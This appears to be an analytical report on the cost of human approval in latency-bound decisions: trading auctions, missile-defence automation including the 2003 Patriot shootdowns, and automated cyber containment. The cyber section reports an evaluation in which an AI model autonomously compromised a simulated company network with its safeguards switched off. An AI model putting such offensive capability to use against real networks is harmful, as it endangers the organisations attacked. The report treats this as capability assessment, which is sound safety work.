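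A firm that is faster than its rivals by δ seconds gains from its lead only if news arrives so close to an auction that the firm can still react and its rivals can't. If auctions take place every τ seconds, this happens for a fraction δ/τ of news. With a lead of 10 microseconds and an auction every tenth of a second, that is one piece of news in 10,000. Even then, if several firms are fast enough to try for the same stale offer, they have to outbid one another, and the seller gets most of the benefit.

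The best real-world test of frequent auctions comes from an exchange that dropped them. Taiwan's stock exchange held an auction every five seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. Indriawan and colleagues compared its 100 largest stocks with similar stocks in South Korea. After the switch, the amount that market makers lost to better-informed or faster traders rose by 36.4% relative to South Korea. Trading costs rose by only 5.1%, because market makers' other costs and profits fell. In the less heavily traded stocks, these two effects cancelled out, and prices did not clearly reflect news faster.

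Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) compares the same switch with trading in Hong Kong and concludes the opposite, that continuous trading narrowed spreads and made it easier to trade. Citadel Securities is a large high-frequency trader, so it has an interest in the answer. The Korean comparison also looks more careful, because it matches stocks individually and gives similar results whether or not the first months of the pandemic are included. Still, the switch was a single event at a very unusual time, and the Taiwanese evidence supports a small saving at most.

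Trading volume rose after the switch. Exchanges earn more when people trade more, which gives them a reason to prefer continuous trading even if investors would be better off with auctions. Jagannathan (2019), in *On Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks*, found that matching a given set of orders once a second produces nearly the same trades and prices as matching them continuously. But he notes that auctions have not caught on, and calls for experiments to find what academic research may be missing.

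Speed bumps leave continuous trading in place but delay incoming orders. The US exchange operator IEX sends every order through a 38-mile coil of fibre-optic cable, which delays it by 350 microseconds. IEX's software watches prices on other exchanges and cancels or updates offers that are about to become stale. News of a price change takes between 185 and 341 microseconds to travel between the main exchanges' data centres in New Jersey, so the software can often act on it while a sniper's order is still in the coil.

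IEX has used the delay for shares since 2016, and in 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, approved it for options. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a set price by a certain date. US exchanges list about 1.5 million options but only 11,000 shares, and one change in a share's price can make hundreds of offers stale at once. Citadel Securities challenged the approval in court, where its lawyer argued that the rule favours "one sophisticated set of market participants", according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026).

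A federal appeals court rejected the challenge in May in *Citadel Securities LLC versus U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, an opinion by Judge Rosenbaum (2026). The ruling provides little evidence of how well the delay works. The court deferred to the SEC both on whether there was a problem and on whether the remedy was effective, as a commentary on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, points out.

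Neither design gives a person time to review an order, since nobody can read one in 350 microseconds and a tenth of a second is shorter than most people's reaction time. An exchange would have to wait much longer between auctions to allow for human judgment. In Jagannathan's analysis, auctions a minute apart make price crashes significantly less severe. A minute would also give a trader time to at least look at an unusual price. Similarly, a five-second halt in futures trading helped to end the "Flash Crash" of 2010.

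### What people still decide

The London data contain about 51 million messages a day. At most half came from traders, because the exchange answers every message it receives. If a person could approve an order or cancellation in one second, about 840 people could keep up with all of them over an 8.5-hour trading day. A firm could hire enough reviewers, but every order would still arrive at least a second late because a person had to decide on it, and the races are over in less than a thousandth of a second.

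The argument from competition is right on this point. A firm that required human approval for each order would win no races, and such firms have disappeared from this kind of trading. However, most of the decisions people gave up are very small. Only about one race in a hundred for a FTSE 100 share was worth more than £45. In this report's terms, the orders are latency-bound, but hardly any are consequential individually.

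The serious losses come from a faulty program that repeats its error thousands of times, as at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012. The important decisions are therefore which program to run, how much money to give it and when it must stop. People make these decisions and can usually take days over them. Computers then enforce the limits at trading speed. For example, the London exchange's systems run risk checks on each order before trying to match it.

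Today's AI models don't obviously change this division of work. The fastest traders in the London data needed 29 microseconds to react to a message from the exchange. A large language model that took a fifth of a second to answer would be about 7,000 times slower, and would lose these races just as a person would. A small model built into a chip could be much faster, but it would be another narrow tool like those these firms already use. Large models are more likely to take over the slower work of finding strategies, writing trading programs and setting limits. Trading firms publish little about this, so it is hard to know how much of that work models already do. If firms do hand it over, they may well do so to save on wages or get better results, since microseconds don't matter there.

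Most investors can still decide slowly. Suppose a pension fund is considering a £10 million purchase of shares. Latency arbitrage will cost it about £530, whether it decides in an hour or a month. If the shares return 8% a year on average, waiting one trading day costs about £3,200. Suppose also that a day of further checking lowers the chance of a mistake from 3% to 2%, and that a mistake would lose 10% of the money. The check then saves £10,000 on average, so it is worth doing if the reviewers' time costs less than £6,800. A fund that trades on company announcements has less time, because other investors read the same announcements and the price may already reflect the news after a day's review.

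## Missile defence

A missile defence finds an incoming missile with radar or satellites and tries to destroy it before it arrives, usually with another missile or a burst of gunfire. Unlike a trading firm, which has to be faster than its rivals, a missile defence has to meet a deadline, which depends on how far away the missile is when the defender first sees it and how fast it flies. If a person approves firing just before the deadline, the defender may have time for only one shot.

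### How flight time sets the window

A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the water, so the curve of the Earth hides it from a ship's radar for most of its flight. A radar 25 metres above the sea can detect a missile at a height of 5 metres from about 30 km away. A missile flying at 1 km a second reaches the ship 30 seconds later. In that time the crew and their machines must detect it, identify it as hostile, assign a weapon to it and intercept it. A more powerful radar on the ship would not give them more time, because the missile would still be below the horizon, but a radar on an aircraft would.

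Machines need only a few of those seconds. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), says the British Rapier system takes six seconds from detecting a target to launching a missile. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021) lists similar times for the French Crotale and the Dutch Goalkeeper.

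Suppose the ship also launches after six seconds, and its interceptor averages 1 km a second. The interceptor meets the missile 12 km from the ship. If it misses and the ship needs two seconds to notice, a second interceptor can still meet the missile 5 km out. If a person takes another 15 seconds to examine the target and approve the first shot, the first interceptor meets the missile 4.5 km out, and a second would meet it little more than 1 km from the ship, which is probably too late. If each interceptor works 70% of the time, the delay raises the missile's chance of getting through from 9% to 30%.

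The ship could restore the 9% by firing two interceptors at once, if they don't fail for the same reason. It would then use two per attacker instead of an average of 1.3, and *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) points out that interceptors such as Patriot missiles are expensive and in short supply. So the ship can make up for the effect of human review on its defence against a single missile by firing extra interceptors. If ten missiles came at once, a lone reviewer would have 1.5 seconds for each. Ten reviewers would remove the queue, but each would still have only 15 seconds to work out whether a mark on a screen is an enemy missile.

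Some attacks leave no time for human review. Tanks carry small defensive systems that shoot at incoming anti-tank missiles. According to a report that SIPRI cites, a system that takes 0.3 seconds to react can stop a typical missile only if the enemy fired it from at least 400 metres away. All 17 models that SIPRI identified complete the whole process without human approval.

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target and spends most of that time coasting through space. If the defender plans to intercept it there, a commander usually has some minutes to decide. Intercepting it earlier, while its engine is burning, is attractive because it has not yet released its warheads and decoys, but the burn lasts only about three to five minutes.

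Suppose a missile's engine burns for 180 seconds, satellites need 50 seconds to detect the missile and work out its path, and an interceptor in orbit averages 5 km a second. Without review, the interceptor can reach a missile up to 650 km away. A 30-second review cuts that to 500 km, so each interceptor covers about 40% less area, and the defender needs roughly 70% more of them in orbit. This rough calculation suggests that human review of such shots would be physically possible but very expensive, at least if the attacker launched only a few missiles.

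### What the automatic modes leave to people

SIPRI found that at least 89 countries have automatic air defences. Many can run with a human either in the loop or on the loop. Three American systems show how much on-the-loop control leaves to the operator.

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun used as a ship's last defence. Its computer checks whether an object is approaching, whether its path leads to the ship and how fast it is moving. The crew can adjust the range of target speeds at which the gun will engage. SIPRI says that operators of air defences generally also load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft, although guns of this kind rarely have equipment to ask an aircraft to identify itself. Once the crew switches Phalanx to automatic, it selects the most urgent threat and fires.

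The operator can still stop the gun, but has very little time to do so. Goalkeeper, a similar gun, has a range of 2 km, which the missile in the example covers in two seconds. The human decision is therefore almost entirely whether to switch the gun on. This is fairly safe at sea, because few civilian aircraft fly straight at a warship at high speed. Defense One (2025) reports that automation is also increasing in drone defences on land, where a mistake is more likely to hurt someone.

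Aegis links the radar, computers and missiles of most large US warships, and its radar can track more than 100 targets, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System*. The crew sets priorities beforehand, based on the ship's position and expected threats. The computer can then match weapons to targets and fire. SIPRI says crews reserve the fully automatic mode for defending the ship against cruise missiles.

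Rich Calabrese, a director at Lockheed Martin, which makes Aegis, describes the operator's role as "command by negation", in which the system goes ahead unless a person forbids it. In The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy’s Ever-Evolving Aegis*, he says events move too fast for an operator to be in the loop. Lockheed sells the automation, and his claim is too broad because it fits a missile 30 seconds away but not an unidentified aircraft ten minutes away.

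Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and shorter-range ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if the operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator intervenes. In both modes the operator can abort the interceptor in flight. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for fighting a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft and airliners, where identifying targets is much harder. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but they began to rely on it in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi ballistic missiles came too fast for an operator to direct each engagement.

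Hawley's main criticism is that once Patriot's automatic mode is on, the crew has few ways to influence a decision short of stopping it. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, is less worried. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), he says that both Patriot and Aegis can return quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby. But someone has to notice that the switch is necessary.

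### The 2003 Patriot shootdowns

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an electronic identification request and got no reply. The battery's crew fired, killing both airmen.

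The Patriot battery's human crew made the decision to fire on the Tornado. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), they had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, but the US Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system.

The British inquiry also blamed several problems that existed long before that minute. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered weapons worldwide instead of only those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. The battery lacked the codes for a second identification method, and its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could not see the wider air picture.

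Whether the crew should have waited depends on how likely the object was to be a real missile. Call that chance q. Suppose that waiting 20 seconds would lower the chance of stopping a real missile by 10 percentage points, and would give a friendly aircraft a 50% chance of being recognised. If losing the battery and losing the aircraft are equally bad, waiting is better when

(1 − q) × 0.5 > q × 0.1,

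which means whenever q is below about 83%. If losing the battery is five times as bad, the threshold falls to 50%. A crew that believes its computer is practically never wrong will fire at once under either assumption.

After this accident, commanders left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that people could take a second look before anything fired. In early April, radar interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the screens. According to Hawley, the officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare for a shot. With the batteries still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no missile, locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. The safeguard failed because the officer did not know, or forgot, that making the launchers ready also authorised them to fire.

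*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) records that US Patriot units fired at 11 targets in the war, of which nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18%. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, so Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft per 20,000 missions. Because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, even a very low rate of misidentification made friendly aircraft a large share of the targets.

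A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the identification equipment performed very poorly, that the air defence systems shared too little information, and that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. The task force recommended giving operators more control. An Army briefing in 2003 had already advised crews to run Patriot manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Army's inquiry criticised training that emphasised rote drills over judgment.

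More operator control helps only if operators can use it. Hawley says people are very bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right and stepping in at the correct moment. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, regardless of the rules. He still supports near-autonomous defence against a large ballistic missile attack, where an operator who interfered too much could let missiles through.

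After the second accident, the Air Force let Patriot units fire only with its specific permission, a process too slow for many ballistic missile attacks. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Before the restriction, Patriot had engaged all nine missiles that threatened its defended areas and almost certainly succeeded each time. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the slower procedure did no harm.

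### Golden Dome's adjustable automation

Golden Dome is a US programme to defend the whole country against missiles, with some interceptors in orbit. President Trump ordered the planning in January 2025. According to Arms Control Today's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, plans to finish a first stage by 2028, mostly by linking existing systems, and a second by 2035. The first large tests focused on command software and the links between sensors and weapons, DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports.

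Guetlein said in September 2026 that control of the system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automated as the threat accelerates. A year earlier, Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, argued that the timelines require fully autonomous command and control (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). The Pentagon has also asked companies for AI that can identify space and missile threats within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. The software must be able to run with human approval, under human supervision or fully automatically, so the request does not settle how much control humans will keep.

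Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, object that Guetlein's description leaves out who changes the setting. Somebody must decide whether the threat has accelerated, which shots the system may then take by itself, and which it must not take. An enemy might also learn what triggers the change. They accept that nobody could approve each shot in a large attack, and they support the programme. They propose writing the rules in advance and rehearsing them, as Israel does for its missile warnings.

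Guetlein's priorities strengthen the objection. He wants Golden Dome to protect first against attacks by rogue states and "decapitation", a surprise attack on a country's leaders. A surprise attack would probably begin while the system was still in its peacetime setting. Somebody would have to recognise the attack and raise the level of automation before the system could respond at full speed, and that decision would also be latency-bound. The people with authority to make it might also be among the targets. A rule that automatically raised the level of automation, for example when satellites detected more than a set number of launches, would avoid the delay. But an enemy who knew the number could stay just below it or trigger the change on purpose.

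Gopalaswamy and Dant give three cases in which a defence failed after its sensors had worked or an enemy had come within reach:

- **Langley, Virginia:** In December 2023, drones flew over a US air base on 17 nights in a row. The base detected them but could not establish what they were for, and nobody there had the authority to act.
- **Tower 22, Jordan:** In January 2024, an attack drone arrived as a friendly drone was returning. Nobody fired at it, and it killed three soldiers.
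- **The Red Sea:** US warships stopped hundreds of drones launched by Yemen's Houthi movement, but with interceptors that cost a hundred times as much as the drones. The authors count this as a failure to assign the right weapon to each target.

Slow human approval does not explain these failures. At Langley, officials had more than two weeks to settle who could act. At Tower 22 and with the Tornado, the problem was telling friend from enemy, though the mistakes were opposite. An automatic system with the same information might also have let the drone through or shot down the friendly aircraft. Software might well have chosen cheaper weapons in the Red Sea, but the ships did fire in time. Gopalaswamy and Dant work in the defence industry and want the government to buy this decision software separately, so they have a reason to emphasise its importance. But their own examples show that a faster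 system would not have been enough.

### Firing, targeting and going to war

Military decisions are made on at least three levels, and the time available differs greatly between them. A crew has seconds, or at most minutes, to decide whether to fire an interceptor. A commander choosing what to attack has anywhere from minutes to days. A government deciding whether to go to war normally has days or more.

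Missile defence is the best military example of the argument that human review is too slow, because the success of an interception often depends on how quickly the interceptor is fired, and an error can destroy a ship or a friendly aircraft. But the decision to fire is also unusually easy to automate. An attacking missile can be recognised by its speed and direction, and there are few innocent explanations for a crewless object flying towards a warship. The Patriot accidents happened where those signs were less reliable.

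Time pressure varies more when choosing targets. A bridge stays in place, so a planner has time to check who is near it and whether destroying it is worthwhile, but a mobile missile launcher may drive away within minutes. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US military developed a small flying weapon called LOCAAS to deal with such launchers. It could search 62 square miles and attack anything that matched its list of targets. Work says it passed its tests, but the Pentagon never put it into service because leaders feared it would attack the wrong things. In this case, time pressure was not enough to justify removing the human decision.

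People make serious mistakes at this level too. Work cites an analysis of the war in Afghanistan in which misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by US forces, and human operators made most of the errors. That is a good reason to give operators better software for identifying targets, but not to remove them when the target can wait an hour. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* likewise argues that the decision itself will still need human control, even though it expects automation to transform how forces gather information and act on it.

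A government rarely has to decide quickly whether to go to war. The main exception is when it believes nuclear missiles are on their way and thinks it must launch its own before they land. False alarms are especially dangerous in that situation. A government whose weapons would survive the attack has less need to decide before the missiles arrive.

The need to fire interceptors quickly does not by itself justify automation at the other two levels. An automatic defence may even reduce the need for such automation, because if it stops the first missiles, the government has more time to find out who fired them and decide how to respond. This benefit depends on the defence working and on both sides keeping their automated forces from escalating the conflict before leaders can intervene.

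The levels are harder to separate when a defender tries to stop a missile early. Calabrese says that Aegis can help a crew decide whether to "shoot the archer", that is, destroy the ship, aircraft or launcher before it can fire. That is a choice of target, and it could start a war if the other side did not intend to fire. Interceptors in orbit raise a similar problem. In the first minute or two of flight, an attack may look much like a missile test or a satellite launch. If the system shoots down another country's rocket by mistake, it has taken a step that a government would normally consider for days.

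## Responding to cyberattacks

An employee installs what looks like a browser update, and a criminal group gains control of her laptop. The company's security software raises an alert, and the security team must decide whether to disconnect the laptop from the network. Disconnecting it will stop an intruder but will needlessly interrupt her work if the alert is false. Unlike a missile-defense crew, which can calculate how long it has to decide from the missile's speed, the security team doesn't know how long it has, because it doesn't know how fast the intruder will move or even whether there is one.

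### The stages of an intrusion

Most serious intrusions involve five stages, and defenders have a different amount of time at each:

1. Entry: the intruder gains control of one machine or account. In some attacks, a second criminal group has its own software there within seconds.
2. Spread: the intruder moves to other machines. In 2025, criminals took about half an hour on average to do this.
3. Theft or encryption: the intruder copies data, or encrypts it and demands a ransom. In one 2025 case, the copying began within four minutes of entry.
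4. Discovery: the company learns of the intrusion. This can happen at any point after entry, but it often takes weeks.
5. Repair: the company removes the intruder, restores its systems and closes the hole. This can take anywhere from hours to months.

The half-hour figure comes from CrowdStrike, a US security company that measures "breakout time", the time between an attacker's entry and first move to another machine (CrowdStrike, 2026). Breakout time for criminal groups averaged 29 minutes in 2025, which CrowdStrike describes as 65% faster than in 2024. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds.

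Some criminal groups specialise in breaking in and then hand over their access to another group, often one that uses ransomware. The median time from entry to hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a report from Mandiant, a Google business that investigates intrusions. Such hand-offs appeared in 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

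The hand-off is so fast because the first group now installs the second group's software during the break-in, instead of selling the access later on an underground forum. The second group may take longer than those 22 seconds to act. In one case, it began hands-on activity about 70 minutes after the infection, then destroyed the victim's backups and encrypted its machines. A defender who had acted within the hour could have prevented most of the damage.

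### Why the figures range from seconds to weeks

Mandiant also found that the median time from entry to discovery, or "dwell time", rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 days in 2025. This is compatible with the much shorter times because each figure measures the time to a different event. An intruder might enter at 10:00 on a Monday, have a second group's software in place 22 seconds later and control another machine by 10:29, two weeks before the company finds out.

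The figures also cover different attackers. Criminals who want a ransom benefit from working fast and reveal themselves when they demand the money, while spies benefit from staying hidden. The median dwell time was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had obtained remote IT jobs under false identities. Help Net Security attributes the rise in the overall median largely to these long cases, so the rise is not good evidence that defenders have become slower at catching criminals.

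All these figures come from companies that sell security. CrowdStrike sells software that detects and stops intruders, and it concludes that security teams must "operate faster than the adversary to win". Companies probably call Mandiant mostly after an attack has succeeded, so its cases leave out many intrusions that simple defences stopped. Other sellers then exaggerate the numbers. In *5 steps to match ai cyber defense with agentic threat*, the consulting firm EY says an AI attack now takes 27 seconds to breach an organisation's defences. CrowdStrike's 27 seconds was its fastest case, and it was measured from a point when the intruder was already inside.

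### The case for automatic containment

Containment software can isolate a machine within seconds of an alert. It blocks every connection except one to the security team, who can examine the machine and reconnect it if nothing is wrong. Losing some working time on a wrongly isolated laptop is less harmful than letting an intruder spread and possibly losing the company's data.

A rough model shows how much waiting matters. Suppose breakout times follow an exponential distribution with CrowdStrike's average of 29 minutes. The chance that an intruder has spread within t minutes is then

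1 − e^(−t/29).

If an alert waits 45 minutes in a queue and an analyst then takes 15 minutes to examine it, 87% of intruders will have spread before she decides. Without the queue, 40% will have. More analysts could therefore remove just over half of the risk by eliminating the queue, but not the part that comes from the time spent examining each alert.

Removing the queue is also expensive, because attackers work at night and at weekends, so an extra analyst has to be on duty around the clock. At $60 an hour, that costs about $526,000 a year. If an intruder who spreads does an extra $200,000 of damage, removing the queue saves about $94,000 per intrusion, so the company would need about six intrusions a year to justify the expense. Automatic isolation removes both the queue and the 15 minutes.

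However, it will sometimes cut off a healthy machine. Let q be the chance that an alert is real, and F the cost of wrongly isolating the machine until an analyst releases it. Isolating first is better than a 15-minute review without a queue when

q × 0.4 × $200,000 > (1 − q) × F.

Isolating a laptop on a false alert might cost $100, in which case isolating it before human review is better if more than about one alert in 800 is real. For a server that handles a retailer's payments, the cost might be $80,000, and isolating it first is better only if the alert is more likely to be real than false.

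Suppose a company gets 1,000 laptop alerts a month, of which two are real. Isolating every laptop costs $99,800 in interrupted work and prevents an average of $160,000 of damage. Analysts still spend 250 hours examining the alerts, so the company saves nothing on wages. The only change is that each laptop is offline while an analyst examines it. Managers who hear 998 complaints a month may well switch the system off despite the net benefit. An intruder might also set off false alarms to make the software shut down the company's machines.

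Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, is wary of automated defence. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports Chismon's argument that attackers can use AI more freely because they can easily tell whether an attack worked and a failed attempt does them little harm. Defenders often can't tell whether an action helped, and they make changes to live systems, where a bad firewall rule can cause the disruption they wanted to prevent. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

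That is too strict for a single laptop, and the NCSC's guidance leaves room for exceptions. It judges the risk of automating an action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Isolating one laptop is low-risk on all five, while isolating the payment server is high-risk on at least impact and criticality. The NCSC is also planning a national system called Cyber Shield, which would automatically block known malicious sites, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*. The plans also include AI agents that detect and contain attackers, but Chismon says defenders can't yet rely on such agents.

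### The dispute over "machine speed"

In *Machine Speed is a lie*, Marcus Hutchins (2026), who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, rejects two claims that security vendors often make, that AI has made attackers move at machine speed and that only AI can stop them. He points out that attacks have spread automatically since 1988, when a student's program called the Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours. In 2003, the SQL Slammer worm doubled the number of infected machines every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable one within ten minutes. Large language models are very slow by comparison. Hutchins says that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello".

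These examples show that attacks were already fast before AI. But Slammer repeated one fixed procedure, so a company that had patched the vulnerability it exploited was safe from it. Breaking into a well-defended network has usually taken a skilled person who adapts to what they find, and AI may now be able to adapt in this way.

Hutchins's argument about defence is stronger. He argues that companies should prevent intrusions instead of trying to react faster, and that the measures that stop even the fastest attacks don't require AI. These measures include dividing a network into segments, changing passwords and other credentials regularly, and automatic quarantine. A blogger's reply, flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, agrees with these measures but criticises his use of evidence. Hutchins accepts CrowdStrike's breakout times but dismisses its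 finding that activity by attackers using AI rose 89% in a year, although both come from CrowdStrike's own data.

Hutchins and the vendors seem to agree that software should isolate a suspicious machine without waiting for a person, since automatic quarantine is on his list. They disagree about whether that software needs AI and how much it can achieve in a badly protected network.

Prevention can also give people more time to decide. Suppose a company divides its network so that an intruder needs four hours on average to reach another machine. In the model above, 6% of intruders would then spread during a 15-minute review, down from 40%.

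### What current AI models can do

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how well AI models can attack a simulated company network without human help. The network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in all 12 attempts. The median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, needed 42.6 hours and $429, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

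These times cannot be compared with CrowdStrike's 29 minutes, which cover only the attacker's first move to another machine. An analyst who takes 15 minutes per alert could examine about 60 alerts in 15.4 hours. But no security team was watching the simulated network, so the test does not show whether one would have noticed the attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

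The price may matter more to defenders than the speed. An attacker with $10,000 could make about 60 such attempts at $168 each. If many more intruders can afford a skilled attack, analysts will have more alerts and longer queues, even if each intrusion takes as long as before. Criminals can't simply use the model that AISI tested, since the public version has safeguards. But the NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency attributes the attacks' low cost partly to cheap, capable open models. These attackers exploited no new weaknesses, which supports Hutchins's emphasis on prevention.

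### Patching under time pressure

A patch is a software update that fixes a flaw. A careful company tests a patch before installing it, because a bad one can stop the systems it is meant to protect. Testing usually takes days, and attackers may use the flaw in the meantime.

Attackers often act before a company has a patch to test. Help Net Security reports that, on average, the first attack on a flaw came 63 days after the patch's release in 2018 and an estimated seven days before it in 2025. CrowdStrike reports that attackers exploited 42% of vulnerabilities before public disclosure. Both figures presumably cover only flaws that attackers exploited at some point. Approving patches faster cannot prevent these early attacks. But the first attacks may hit only a few targets, and most companies may still have time to install the patch before anyone attacks them.

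In early August 2026, the security firm Calif, working with an OpenAI model, found a way to take over machines running PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. The repair took about ten weeks of secret work and changed some 200 files, according to Pearlman (2026), in *PHP2Shell*. Details leaked on 20 October, and the PHP project released the emergency patches the next day, earlier than planned. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first known attack attempts to 17 October and says mass activity began shortly after the release.

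Slow approval caused little of this delay. The ten weeks went mainly into writing the patch and getting it to large web hosts before attackers learned of the flaw. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes how website operators were busy on the day of the release finding out whether they ran PHP, where to get the patch and how to tell whether it had installed. A company with a complete list of its software could have skipped much of that work and spent the time testing.

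The expected mass break-ins did not follow. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, credited the secret preparation and the difficulty of exploiting the flaws. He also warned at the end of October that many servers still lacked the patch.

Hurried patching is risky, but there is little evidence that it caused the series of outages in November. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes a security executive who says emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without full testing. The US director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that patching after the PHP alert had caused one of the outages, at the National Security Agency. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) quotes him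 but adds that the agency described the work as "scheduled routine maintenance". The government said nothing indicated that the outages were linked. Microsoft traced its own outage to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer, so a fix can also fail after a slow rollout.

Whether to test a patch before installing it depends on the flaw it fixes. Suppose a two-day test lowers the chance that the patch causes an outage from 2% to 0.5%, and an outage costs $1 million. The test saves $15,000 on average. If a break-in would cost $5 million, testing is worthwhile as long as the chance of a break-in during those two days is below 0.3%.

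For most flaws, the chance of an attack is probably well below that threshold. Researchers and companies disclosed about 100,000 flaws in 2026, and the security firm VulnCheck knows of real attacks on 1,363 of them, or 1.4%. The chance that one of these attacks hits a particular company in a given two-day period is much smaller. But for a public web server running PHP in late October, when mass attacks were under way, the chance could easily have been above 0.3%.

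Choosing which patches to rush is the difficult part, and the number of patches makes it harder. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. If 1.4% of them are typical targets, about 17 need urgent attention, but nobody knows in advance exactly which. Spending half an hour on each of the 1,200 would take 600 hours. Software that ranks the flaws could ease this shortage of reviewers while people keep the final decision.

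Companies can also reduce the number of urgent decisions. After the AISI results, the NCSC advised organisations to patch within hours and expose fewer systems to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). If outsiders can't reach a server directly, its owner usually has more time to test a patch.

### What a human approval costs at each stage

The table uses the reported times and the assumptions above. The latency-bound decisions come mostly in the first hour.

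| Stage | Decision | Time available | Cost of waiting for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Block a known malicious file or site | Seconds | The approval nearly always comes too late |
| Spread | Isolate a laptop | 29 minutes on average | 40% of intruders spread during a 15-minute review |
| Spread | Isolate a critical server | 29 minutes on average | The same risk, but review may prevent a costly outage |
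| Theft | Stop a large transfer of data | Sometimes minutes | The company can't get back what has already left |
| Discovery | Investigate and remove a hidden spy | Often weeks or months | One hour adds about 0.03% to a stay of 122 days |
| Repair | Install a patch | Hours to weeks | Small for most flaws, large during mass attacks |
| Repair | Restore, rebuild or pay a ransom | Usually days | Each hour may prolong the outage |

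Isolating a critical server is the hardest of these decisions because both acting and waiting can cause a serious loss. In a fast attack, the outcome depends on how quickly someone decides, but isolating the server by mistake could stop a hospital's records system or a bank's payments. For a few such servers, it may be worth keeping someone on call who has the authority to decide and already knows what isolation would shut down. Meanwhile, the company could let software isolate the laptops around the server, which would slow many intruders before they reached it.

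Companies can also make late decisions about encryption less damaging. Ransomware groups now try to destroy backups so that the victim must pay or rebuild. Kutscher recommends storing backups separately from the main network, in a form that nobody can alter. An intruder can still encrypt the company's machines, but managers can restore them and have time to decide what to do next.

A company loses little by deliberating over how to remove a spy who has been in its network for four months. Deliberating may even help, since removing the spy from one machine could prompt them to hide better on the others. The main time limit is often how long the evidence lasts. Many companies delete their activity logs after 90 days, while Mandiant has seen some intruders stay for nearly 400 days. By the time a company discovers an intrusion that long, it may no longer be able to find out how the spy got in.

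## What slow decisions cost ordinary businesses

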